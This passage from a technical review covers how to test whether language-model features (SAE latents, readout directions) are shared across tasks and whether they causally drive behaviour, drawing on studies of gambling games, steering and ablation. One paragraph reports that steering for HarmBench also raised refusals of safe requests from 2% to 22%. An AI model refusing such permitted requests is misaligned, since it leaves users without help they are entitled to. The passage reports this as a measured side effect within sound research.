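where the coefficients $\gamma$ are nonzero only for the direct causes, and the error term $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of those causes and has the same distribution in every setting. Their method tests every subset of variables to see whether one such equation fits all the settings. It then reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. The true set of causes should be one of those subsets, so a variable that appears in all of them should be a cause.

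Suppose prompt length is one of the variables, and a latent tracks length closely in trivia but hardly at all in web search. An equation that uses only the latent will predict errors better in trivia than in web search, so it fails. If the tasks also differ in average length, no subset without length will fit, and the method will report length and leave out the latent. But if length, the latent and the outcome have the same joint distribution in every task, either variable alone can pass. Those two subsets share no variable, so the method reports neither. Peters and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the method avoids reporting a false cause when the data can't identify the real one.

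The assumptions are hard to satisfy in a language model. The main version of the method requires that no unmeasured confounder affects the outcome, and that the settings don't differ in anything that directly affects the outcome. If biomedical questions are harder for reasons that none of the measured latents capture, there may be no subset that passes. Testing every subset is also impossible for 32,768 latents. A researcher could use the method on ten latents from an earlier screen, which have 1,024 subsets, but the other latents would then be unmeasured.

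Li and colleagues' multi-environment knockoff filter extends the knockoff method to several tasks and is designed for much larger searches. The null hypothesis is that, in at least one task, the latent adds nothing to what the other variables predict. In that task, a null latent is as likely to score below its artificial decoy as above it, so it can score above its decoys in every task at most half the time. The method uses this to estimate how many false positives it has selected and control the false discovery rate (FDR). If the researcher includes prompt length as an extra column, a latent that predicts errors only through length will count as null.

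Unmeasured confounders are harder to remove. Li and colleagues prove that a consistent association implies a causal effect if, in at least one setting, the variable is independent of the unmeasured causes given the other measured variables. Their main application is genetics, where a harmless variant can be associated with a disease because people inherit it together with a harmful one nearby. The two may be inherited together in one population but not in another, so requiring the association in both populations removes the harmless variant. The condition is stricter for a claim about only some of the settings. If the claim is about two tasks out of three, the confounder has to be absent in at least two.

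The way researchers choose questions can create the same problem. If every dataset keeps only questions that are long or obscure, then all the short questions are obscure. A latent for length may therefore correlate negatively with errors in every dataset, even if length has no effect on difficulty. Li and colleagues show that requiring consistency across datasets removes such an association if all the relevant variables are measured and at least one dataset selects its questions without regard to length.

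Their theorem also assumes that the variables influence the outcome and not the reverse. This assumption is reasonable if the outcome is a wrong answer, because the model computes the latents before it answers. It fails if the outcome is a property of the prompt, such as whether a review is positive, because the prompt determines the activations.

The number of tasks therefore matters less than how they differ. If a latent tracks the letters of the answer options, ten multiple-choice benchmarks may all show the same correlation with errors, and neither method will reveal the confounder unless the researcher has measured it. Adding one task in which the model answers in its own words might be enough to expose it.

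## Can tasks share a direction without sharing components?

Chance and confounders can make tasks look more alike than they are, but testing one component at a time can miss something they share. Cavus and colleagues' readouts transferred between datasets with no selected neurons in common, which suggests that this happens in practice.

### One signal in two neurons

Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and have a correlation of 0.95. Each has a true correlation of 0.3 with wrong answers in both trivia and biomedicine. A sparse readout needs only one of them. With 2,000 questions per task, chance typically creates a gap of about 0.007 between their measured correlations with wrong answers, which can be enough to determine which neuron the readout selects.

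| Task | Neuron 1's correlation with errors | Neuron 2's correlation with errors | Neuron selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.304 | 0.297 | 1 |
| Biomedicine | 0.296 | 0.303 | 2 |

The two lists share no entries, so their Jaccard similarity is zero. But the trivia readout would work almost as well on biomedicine as the readout trained there, with a correlation of 0.296 compared with 0.303. If ten neurons carried the signal equally well, two tasks would select the same one only 10% of the time.

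Testing each neuron's correlation separately avoids this problem, because both neurons would pass in both tasks. It fails when the information is spread thinly across many entries of the activation vector. Suppose the vector has 3,584 independent entries, the width of Gemma-2-9B's residual stream, and 400 of them each have a true correlation of 0.03 with errors, while the rest have none. The best combination of the 400 has a correlation of 0.03 × √400, or 0.6. Yet with 2,000 questions, on average fewer than one of the 400 would pass a Bonferroni correction. Even a crude readout that weights every entry by its measured correlation would have a correlation of about 0.25 with errors on new questions.

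An SAE can cause a similar problem by dividing one concept among several latents. A model might have a single direction for unfamiliar names, while its SAE has one latent for obscure people and another for obscure chemicals. The first latent would track errors in trivia and the second in biomedicine, so neither would pass the test in both tasks. Comparing the vectors that the decoder adds for each latent would help, since two latents split from one direction should have similar vectors.

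### Cosines, readout transfer and left-out tasks

Three common methods compare directions instead of components. The simplest is the cosine between the directions $u$ and $v$ found in two tasks:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.017 for 3,584 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.2 would be hard to explain by chance. A low cosine is harder to interpret. In the example with 400 weak entries, the crude readouts would have a cosine of only about 0.17 even if the true direction were identical in both tasks, because most of each vector is estimation noise. With 20,000 questions per task, the cosine would rise to about 0.67.

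Correlated neurons cause another problem. The two sparse readouts in the first example have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is exactly zero. Their scores, however, have a correlation of 0.95. For any two readouts $w_A$ and $w_B$, the correlation between their scores is

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{(w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A)(w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The cosine leaves out $\Sigma$, so it takes no account of which activations tend to occur together.

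The cosine also depends on how the researcher estimates each direction. A regression readout has weights of roughly

$$w \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in mean activations between wrong and right answers, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on large weights. A large penalty makes $w$ point almost along $\Delta\mu$. A small one gives a lot of weight to directions in which the activations barely vary, and these weights are hard to estimate. In the two-neuron example, the differences in means have a cosine above 0.999 between the tasks. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a real example of how much the method matters, although it compares models rather than tasks. It uses a linear map to carry directions from LLaMA and Qwen into Gemma, then compares them with Gemma's own. For readout weights the cosine is 0.20. It rises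 to 0.50 for LLaMA and 0.64 for Qwen as the directions move towards the difference in means, then turns negative at the difference itself.

Readout transfer measures whether a readout trained on one task makes correct predictions on another. It often agrees with the cosine between the readouts' weights. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), readouts from the middle and late layers of one model have similar weights and can replace each other. Readouts from the early layers are almost perpendicular to the late ones and transfer poorly. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports moderately similar weights across benchmarks and good transfer between them.

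The two measures can also give different results. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies a base model's readout unchanged to a distilled version (one trained further on another model's outputs). The readout still works, although the direction associated with safety has rotated. A linear readout responds only to movement along its weight vector, so activations can move any distance perpendicular to it without changing the score.

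A readout trained on one task can transfer well to another because the tasks share a confounder, such as prompt length, rather than the feature of interest. It can also transfer poorly when the tasks do share the feature, because it may combine the shared signal with something specific to its training task, such as the order of the answer options, that is misleading elsewhere. For the same reason, transfer may work from task A to task B but not from B to A.

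With several tasks, the researcher can leave one out, find a direction in each of the others, and reduce these directions to the one or two dimensions that best summarise them. She then tests whether those dimensions separate the outcomes in the left-out task. If they do, this is good evidence that the other tasks can be used to predict where the information will be, as long as she didn't use the left-out task to choose the layer or the number of dimensions. She should compare the result with what random directions achieve, rather than with chance accuracy. When the two outcomes have very different activations, many random directions will separate them to some extent, at least if she chooses the sign that works better. A confounder common to all the tasks can also produce a positive result.

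### Three gambling games

Lee and colleagues' study of gambling by language models, published in 2025 and heavily revised in 2026, used all three methods and also counted shared latents. Models play three games, starting each with $100. In the slot machine, a bet has a 30% chance of paying three times the stake. In the investment game, the model chooses between three risky options and a safe one that ends the game. In the mystery wheel, it either spins a wheel with four zones or stops playing. Every risky choice loses 10% of the stake on average, so the best way to keep the money is to stop at once.

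All six models that played the slot machine went bankrupt more often when they could choose the size of their bets. LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 72% of games when it could choose its bets and in 0.4% when every bet was $10. For Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 5.4% with bets it chose and zero with fixed bets.

The internal analysis covers only these two models. For each task, Lee and colleagues trained a readout on 200 SAE latents at layer 22 to predict outcomes such as betting aggression (the bet as a share of the balance) and loss chasing. They split the games into five groups, keeping all the rounds of a game together, then trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. They used only the training games to select the latents and to estimate the effects of balance and round number, which they removed from the outcome. For a yes-or-no measure of loss chasing on LLaMA's mystery wheel, the readout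 explains 29% of the variation. Estimating those effects from all the data instead raises this to 78%, because information about the test games leaks into training.

On Gemma, the readouts explained 17% of the variation in betting aggression in the slot machine, 20% in the investment game and 7% in the mystery wheel. On LLaMA, they explained 11%, 27% and 7%. To test for chance, the researchers shuffled the outcomes within each game among rounds with similar balances. In each of the four cases they tested, the real readout did better than all 20 shuffles. This gives a p-value of 0.048, which is the lowest possible with 20 shuffles and wouldn't be significant after correcting for four tests. But the gaps were wide enough that more shuffles would probably have given much smaller p-values.

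It is less clear that the latents add much to what the game's history already predicts. On Gemma's slot machine, adding them to a basic game log raised the explained variation from 14.0% to 20.5%. With a fuller log of 65 variables, they added 4.4 percentage points when the researchers kept each game's rounds together, but only 0.2 points when they kept matching game states together.

### Similar latents, different readouts

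To compare directions, Lee and colleagues used a different outcome, whether a game ended in bankruptcy or the model stopped voluntarily, and trained the readouts on raw activations rather than latents. The table shows Gemma's results at layer 22 and the number of latents each pair of games shared among the 200 selected for betting aggression.

| Games | Cosine between readouts, Gemma | AUROC after transfer, Gemma | Shared latents, Gemma | Shared latents, LLaMA |
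|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine and investment | 0.042 | 0.746 from investment to slot machine | 112 | 28 |
| Slot machine and mystery wheel | −0.026 | 0.920 from slot machine to wheel, 0.883 from wheel to slot machine | 135 | 25 |
| Investment and mystery wheel | −0.026 | 0.826 from investment to wheel | 121 | 11 |

Gemma's readouts are almost perpendicular but transfer well, as in the two-neuron example. On LLaMA, the cosine between the slot machine and investment readouts is also close to zero (0.038), but only the slot machine readout transfers to the other task. Its AUROC on the investment game is 0.646–0.749, depending on the layer. The investment readout scores 0.454–0.466 on the slot machine task, slightly worse than guessing.

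Readouts based on latents transferred badly between games. The latents that best predicted loss chasing in the slot machine gave worse predictions than a random baseline when applied to the mystery wheel. Transfer from the mystery wheel to the slot machine also failed. Some latents that indicated risk in the slot machine indicated safety in another game. So two games can share many latents without sharing a rule for predicting the outcome, because a shared rule also requires matching signs and weights.

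The overlap between the selected latents was 56–67% on Gemma but only 5.5–14% on LLaMA. By chance, we would expect about 0.3 shared latents on Gemma and 1.2 on LLaMA, so even LLaMA's overlap is 9 to 23 times the chance level. Lee and colleagues interpret the low overlap as evidence that LLaMA uses different latents for each game. They may be right, but repeating the selection on new rounds of the same game would show how much of the difference between games comes from unstable selection.

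### Leaving out one game

Lee and colleagues also combined the readout directions from all the games into a single subspace. The subspace separated bankruptcies from voluntary stops with an AUROC of 0.865–0.971 on Gemma and at least 0.90 on LLaMA. They treat this as a sign of shared structure, but the subspace contains each game's own direction, so it would separate the endings in every game even if the games had nothing in common.

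Their left-out-task test doesn't have this flaw. On Gemma at layer 22, a single dimension learned from two games had an AUROC on the third of 0.800 for the slot machine, 0.736 for the investment game and 0.524 for the mystery wheel. Random directions scored 0.61–0.69, so the test succeeded for two of the three games. With two dimensions, the scores were 0.837, 0.604 and 0.911, and the test failed for the investment game instead. It succeeded for all three games at layer 12, but the researchers chose that layer as the clearest success in a search over layers, so the result needs checking on new games.

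Balance is an obvious confounder because bankrupt games end with little money, so a direction that tracks balance will separate the two endings in any of the games. When Lee and colleagues removed the effect of balance from every coordinate of the activations, Gemma's scores fell to 0.54–0.55, below the 0.60–0.66 for random directions. The strong transfer between Gemma's readouts may also largely reflect balance.

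LLaMA's scores were 0.657 for the slot machine (against 0.593 for random directions), 0.655 for the investment game (against 0.649) and 0.670 for the mystery wheel (against 0.567). The researchers conclude that the shared direction passes the random-direction control on LLaMA. But the margin for the investment game is only 0.006, so the evidence comes from the other two tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the outcome is a crude measure of risk, because a voluntary stop can follow either cautious play or a profitable run.

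### Adding a direction changes the bets

To test whether directions like these influence the bets, Lee and colleagues added several to the activations at six layers while the models played. The direction from the latent readout had no clear effect on the bets, but one built from the model's own behaviour did. They computed this direction by taking the mean activations from rounds in which the bet was unusually high for the balance and round number, and subtracting the mean from rounds in which it was unusually low. On Gemma, each unit of this direction raised the bet by about 4.6% of the balance, which was 4.4 standard deviations above the average effect of random directions. Removing the direction lowered the average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance on Gemma, and from 21.1% to 15.9% on LLaMA.

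The readout direction failed, apparently because it was restricted to latents. When the researchers trained a readout for the same outcome on raw activations, adding its direction raised Gemma's average bet from 3.4% of the balance at the lowest usable dose to 20.6% at the highest. They did not compare this result with random directions.

The betting directions built from behaviour also resembled each other much more than the bankruptcy readouts did. On Gemma, their cosines were 0.43 between the investment game and the slot machine, 0.57 between the slot machine and the mystery wheel, and 0.67 between the investment game and the mystery wheel. We would expect this if differences in means are easier to estimate than regression weights. But the outcome and the layers also differed, so we can't tell how much of the difference in similarity comes from the method.

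For the cross-task test on Gemma, Lee and colleagues predicted a sign in advance for each of 12 combinations of a direction and a game. They marked two as low-confidence and required eight of the other ten to succeed, but only seven did. The three failures were all on the mystery wheel, which Gemma already spun 82% of the time, so there was little room for an increase.

The count of seven overstates how broad the evidence for sharing is. Three of the ten combinations applied a game's direction to that same game, and three more used a direction derived from all the games. Only four applied one game's direction to a different game, and three of those succeeded. In two of those three, the effect was negative, as predicted. The direction for larger slot machine bets made Gemma choose risky investments less often, and the direction for risky investments lowered its slot machine bets. The games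 seem to share an axis, but moving along it doesn't make the model take more risks in both. On LLaMA, the directions for the investment game and the mystery wheel moved behaviour in their own games the wrong way.

### How the latent counts changed

Neither the 2025 version of the study nor the current one reports how many latents are significant with the same sign in every game. The 2025 version gives an FDR-corrected count for only one model and one game, LLaMA on the slot machine. Of 7,594 active latents, 3,365 differed in activation at the final decision between 211 bankruptcies and 6,189 voluntary stops, with p < 0.001 after correction and a difference in means of more than 0.3 standard deviations.

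That number is too large to be due to chance. With groups of these sizes, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations has a p-value of about 0.00002, so fewer than one null latent should pass. But a confounder could easily explain it. The prompt includes the current balance and the results of recent rounds, which differ greatly between a game that is about to end in bankruptcy and one that the model chooses to leave. We would therefore expect many latents to differ even if none were related to a tendency to gamble.

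The 2025 version also claimed that 441 of the latents controlled gambling outcomes. The revision drops both counts, adds the two other games and Gemma, and describes its readout evidence as correlational. It applies BH to a search for gambling-related phrases in the models' replies, but not to latents. Lee and colleagues have released their code and the models' responses, so another researcher could recompute the activations and run the directional test on every latent in all three games, shuffling outcomes by whole games. Gemma would be the better model to start with, because its games share so many selected latents.

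## Does a consistent correlation show that the model uses the component?

The readout direction that Lee and colleagues built from latents predicted how aggressively the models bet, but adding it to the activations had no clear effect on the bets. A component can carry information that later layers never use. Suppose a latent is active on obscure names. The model gets many questions about obscure people wrong, so the latent correlates with errors in every task. But if later layers ignore the latent, removing it won't change any answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier method, amnesic probing, which removes the information that a readout relies on and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Amnesic probing showed that readouts can be accurate for information that matters little to the task.

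### Ablation, steering and patching

A latent with activation $z_j$ contributes $z_j d_j$ to the activation vector $x$, where $d_j$ is the latent's decoder vector. Researchers intervene by adding an edit $\Delta$ to $x$ and running the rest of the model as usual.

| Intervention | Edit $\Delta$ | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | $-z_j d_j$ | switches the latent off |
| Mean-ablation | $(\bar z_j - z_j)\,d_j$ | sets the latent to its average activation |
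| Patching | $(z_j' - z_j)\,d_j$ | gives the latent the activation it had on another prompt |
| Steering | $\varepsilon d_j$ | pushes the activations a fixed distance along the latent's direction |

Zero-ablating a latent has no effect on prompts where it is inactive. The other three interventions can change the output on those prompts, so they may show what the latent could do rather than what it normally does.

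Running the model again for each of 32,768 latents on every question would take a lot of compute. A cheaper estimate uses the gradient of the output $F$, such as the log-probability of the correct answer:

$$F(x+\Delta) - F(x) \approx \Delta \cdot \nabla F(x)$$

If a latent has an activation of 2 and the log-probability rises by 0.1 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect of switching it off is −0.2. One backward pass gives this estimate for every latent. The estimate is first-order, meaning it assumes the log-probability changes linearly with the activation.

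### Why natural prompts leave the effect open

Guo and colleagues prove that correlations generally can't determine the size or even the sign of an intervention's effect. The argument is easiest to see with two prompts, whose activations are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Take a direction $v$ that is perpendicular to the difference between them, and define

$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,v\cdot(x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero at both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so $F_t$ and $F$ give the same outputs on both prompts for any $t$. Every correlation and readout computed from those prompts is therefore the same too. But steering a distance $\varepsilon$ along $v$ changes $F_t$ by $\varepsilon t$ more than it changes $F$. Since $t$ can be any number, the data are compatible with a large positive effect, a large negative one or none.

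More prompts help only if they vary in new directions, and $n$ prompts cover at most $n-1$ directions. The 2,000 questions in one task of the imaginary study would leave at least 1,585 of the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B's residual stream uncovered. In Guo and colleagues' data, typically more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the directions covered by the prompts, partly because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time.

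The proof covers only what a researcher can learn from recorded activations and outputs. A researcher who also has the model's weights can compute the gradient, which provides the missing information.

### Where a readout's prediction goes wrong

A linear readout also implies a prediction: multiply its slope by the change in the latent. Guo and colleagues show that the difference between this prediction, $\rho$, and the average first-order effect, $\alpha$, has exactly three parts:

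$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

- The Stein residual, $s$, arises because the slope across prompts can differ from the slope at each prompt. Suppose the output is flat at a low level when a latent is below 1 and flat at a high level when it is above 2. A line fitted to prompts from both groups rises steeply, but a small push on any of those prompts does nothing.
- The omitted-variable term, $c$, arises because other activations vary along with the latent, whereas an intervention moves the latent alone. The two identical coordinates in Guo and colleagues' counterexample are an extreme case. This term also covers token positions that the intervention changes and the readout doesn't use.
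- The edit-gradient covariance, $e$, arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. Suppose a latent has an activation of 4 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest, and the output responds to it at a rate of 0.5 only when it is active. Multiplying the averages gives an ablation effect of −0.4 × 0.05, or −0.02. The true average is −0.2. This term is zero for steering because the edit is the same on every prompt.

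### Predicted and actual effects in four models

Guo and colleagues measured these quantities in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving the last letter of a word, completing a pattern and subtracting two-digit numbers. They scored each latent's importance on 7,063 prompts and applied BH at 5% within each task, which selected 799 latent-task pairs. They measured effects on 1,755 other prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, the 481 selected pairs involved 287 distinct latents, so each of these latents passed in about 1.7 tasks on average.

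They compared only prompts that had the same task, answer and length. Otherwise a readout's slope would mostly have reflected differences between answers and between lengths, which made up 63–82% of the slope for the median pair.

The readouts greatly overstated the effects. For steering, the gradient-based effect was typically 3–5% of the size the readout implied. For single-latent ablations, the readouts got the sign right in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for gradient estimates. This was partly because the readouts used only the final token and a prediction of no change counted as a miss.

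Two other results are more favorable to correlation. The edit almost always changed readouts that averaged over all positions, but these readouts still disagreed in sign with the gradient-based effect in 16–54% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of average. For steering, both the readout's slope and the gradient-based effect differed significantly from zero in 141 selected pairs, and their signs agreed in 114 of these (81%). So a clear correlation seems to be some guide to the direction of an effect, but a very poor guide to its size.

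The choice of method also changed which latents looked worth intervening on. Guo and colleagues switched off sets of up to ten latents on held-out prompts. Sets selected by correlation changed the log-probability of the answer by an average of 0.07–0.14 standard deviations, depending on the model, compared with 0.31–2.17 for sets selected by gradients. The gradient method had an advantage because it picked latents to maximise this effect, but it didn't clearly outperform the importance score that Guo and colleagues used with BH.

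First-order estimates also become less accurate for large changes. When the researchers steered by a latent's largest observed activation, the estimate was wrong by more than half for 4–24% of the selected pairs, rising to 65–74% at five times that distance. Errors can also build up when several latents change together. On one prompt about Italy, the estimates for ten latents summed to a rise of 0.18 standard deviations, but the actual effect was a fall of 0.14.

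The groups of comparable prompts were small (three to eleven in the main analyses), and only 23 of the measured pairs came from Llama. The analysis also treats each task separately, so we can't tell from it whether the latents that passed in several tasks had the same effect in each.

### Latents that recur across in-context tasks

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, combined a comparison across tasks with ablation. They used four tasks in which the prompt determines what the model has to do: copy the word that followed an earlier sequence, give the label that the prompt attaches to certain words, complete a rule about invented categories, or translate a word after seeing examples. They used Gemma-2-2B and three types of SAE with about 65,000 latents each.

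They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so they could not correlate a latent's activity with whether the answer was correct. They selected latents that were active at the final token on at least 90% of a task's prompts, consistently across 1,000 different sets of examples or rules. This gave between 4 and 78 latents per task, some of which recurred across tasks. With one type of SAE, the copying task had five latents and the labelling task had nine, and the two tasks shared four (a Jaccard similarity of 0.40).

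Switching off the nine labelling latents together lowered accuracy on that task from 100% to 18.4%. Switching off control sets of nine other latents, chosen for similar activity, left it at 93.6% on average. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, switching off the selected latents lowered accuracy more than switching off the control sets. The resulting accuracy was always at least four standard deviations below the average for the 20 control sets, so luck in choosing the controls can't easily explain the result.

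This is strong evidence that the selected sets matter, but it doesn't isolate the shared latents. The drop in labelling accuracy could come mainly from the five latents not shared with copying. Hoang and colleagues selected every latent that met the 90% rule, so the control latents must have missed it, and their smaller effect may be partly due to lower activity. A latent that is active on almost any text would also meet the rule. Switching off only the shared latents, both in these tasks and in an unrelated one, would help show whether they matter on their own and whether their effect is specific to these tasks.

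Hoang and colleagues then removed latents one at a time and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. They could classify the pattern of changes for 80 of the 239 selected latents, counting each task and SAE separately. For 74 of those 80, the changes were diffuse, and only three latents changed the scores in nearly the same direction on every prompt. We should expect this from a latent that helps with copying, since it has to favour "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. A researcher who measured its effect on a fixed token, rather than on the correct answer, might wrongly conclude that it had no consistent role.

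### Correlation as a filter

Correlation can help researchers choose what to test. In CorrSteer, Cho and colleagues select the latent in each layer that has the strongest positive correlation with success. They then scale its decoder vector by the latent's average activation on successful answers and add it to the activations while the model writes its answer. The table shows the average results for Gemma-2 2B.

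| Benchmark | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 52.2% | 55.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | 59.5% | 62.1% |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6% | 73.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 54.4% | 40.3% |

The GSM8K result had a standard deviation of 24 points across runs. Cho and colleagues suggest that different steps of a calculation need different steering.

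Another version of the method kept only the latents that improved performance on validation data. In Llama-3.1-8B, this kept 27 of 31 latents for HarmBench, 24 for MMLU, 14 for ambiguous BBQ questions and 5 for MMLU-Pro. If any improvement was enough to keep a latent, up to half of the latents would pass by luck, so the filter seems to have worked well for HarmBench and MMLU but not for MMLU-Pro.

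Cho and colleagues also applied the latents selected on one benchmark to others. Across MMLU, MMLU-Pro and the two parts of BBQ, 10 of the 12 transfers raised accuracy. A claim about shared latents needs this kind of causal evidence, but all four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the earlier doubt about answer format applies too. In one run, steering raised MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 56.3%. Forcing the unsteered model to answer A, B, C or D raised it to 55.4%, about three quarters of the gain from steering.

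Cho and colleagues argue that format isn't the main cause, because they kept 89% of the average gain when they steered only with latents described as relating to subjects such as medicine or mathematics. But a latent with a medical description might still make the model more likely to answer with a letter. A better test would be to restrict both the steered and the unsteered model to the four letters.

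Steering improved results on HarmBench, but it also made the model refuse more safe requests. In a separate test, steering at the standard strength raised refusals of harmful requests from 46% to 60% and refusals of safe requests from 2% to 22%, so part of the effect was a general tendency to refuse.

Latents that correlate with failure were less useful. Subtracting the direction of a single negatively correlated latent left MMLU accuracy at 52.2%, and subtracting one in every layer lowered it to 49.5%. This is discouraging for the imaginary study, which looks for latents that are more active on wrong answers. But subtraction also changes the activations on prompts where the latent is inactive, so zero-ablation might work better.

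### Choosing controls

Interventions are subject to the same selection effects as correlations. If the researcher switches off 1,000 latents and reports the one with the largest effect, she needs to measure that effect again on new questions.

Showing that an effect isn't zero is also too easy, because switching off an active latent nearly always changes the output a little. Because she compares the same questions with and without the intervention, even a trivial average change can be highly statistically significant. Comparing the effect with those of other latents she could have chosen is more useful. These should come from the same layer, be active about as often and as strongly, and produce edits of about the same size. If they were rarely active, the selected latent would look important merely because it is active. When she tests a set of latents, the comparison sets should contain the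 same number.

Controls must also leave the model able to do the task. Cho and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU fell to 6.3% when they steered with random latents and to 6.2% when they selected latents using shuffled labels. Both results are far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, though the paper describes them as close to chance. The steering had probably stopped the model from giving valid answers. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that the correlated latents did less harm than arbitrary ones.

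In a more informative comparison, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) learns a direction for correctness from 200 questions and steers with it on 617 others. Moving from the most negative to the most positive steering setting had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for one perpendicular to the learned direction.

The direction that best separates two classes can still be a poor choice for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B follows, such as a request for JSON and a request for plain text. The direction with the best linear separation scored 0.156 on the paper's measure of successful steering and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four readouts, each trained on a different kind of conflict, scored 0.530. Averaging may have helped by canceling whatever is specific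 to each conflict, which would be a practical reason to combine tasks.

### Redundancy can hide a component that matters

A model may use a component even if ablating it has no effect. Suppose the model answers correctly as long as at least one of two latents is active, and both usually are. Switching off one usually leaves the answer unchanged, but switching off both makes it wrong. Later layers might also compensate for a missing signal. Patel and colleagues found a small average effect when they switched off their error-associated latents one at a time, but switching them off together could still have a large effect.

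Gradient estimates have the same weakness, since a small change to either latent has no effect while the other is active. Switching off several latents together can reveal a joint effect, but it doesn't show which of them matter. To find out, the researcher can restore them one at a time and compare the results with those for matched control sets.

A steering experiment can also fail because the push was too weak or the direction was poor. *Representation Without Control* (2026) checks for this. It steers Gemma 3 4B along a direction that distinguishes realised from unrealised gains and losses, and measures the effect on the model's wagers. It also tests whether the same steering changes the model's answer when it is asked directly whether the gain or loss in a prompt is realised or unrealised. If the answer changes but the wagers don't, it is reasonable to conclude that the direction represents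 the distinction but has little influence on betting.

### What a causal claim across tasks requires

Suppose 20 latents are more active on wrong answers in trivia, biomedicine and web search, and have passed the directional test. If a latent contributes to the errors, switching it off should raise the log-probability of the correct answer in all three tasks. The researcher should write down this prediction, along with the type and size of the intervention, before running the intervention on new questions. Log-probability is a better measure than accuracy because it can detect effects too small to change the answer.

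In each task, she can rank the latent's effect among those of matched controls to get a one-sided p-value. She then takes the largest of the three p-values, as in the partial conjunction test, and corrects for the 20 latents. A Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.0025 in every task, which needs at least 399 controls per task.

If she is testing a direction, she should also test it on the task she learned it from, because if it fails there, its failure on another task is uninformative. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) does this with questions about the colour and the material of objects. For each task, it learns a direction that influences whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory, then tests both directions on both tasks. On each task, the direction learned on the other task had some effect, but a substantially smaller one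 than the task's own direction. Some objects in the colour test, but none in the material test, had also been used to learn the directions. The prompts used to learn the directions also differed between the tasks, so the gap may not be entirely due to the tasks themselves.

Fixing the predictions in advance, as Lee and colleagues did for their gambling directions, matters most when the expected sign differs between tasks, because without fixed predictions almost any result can look like a success. Even if the effect has the predicted sign in every task, it could reach the output by different routes, so Pandey used path patching on shared heads to test the connections as well.
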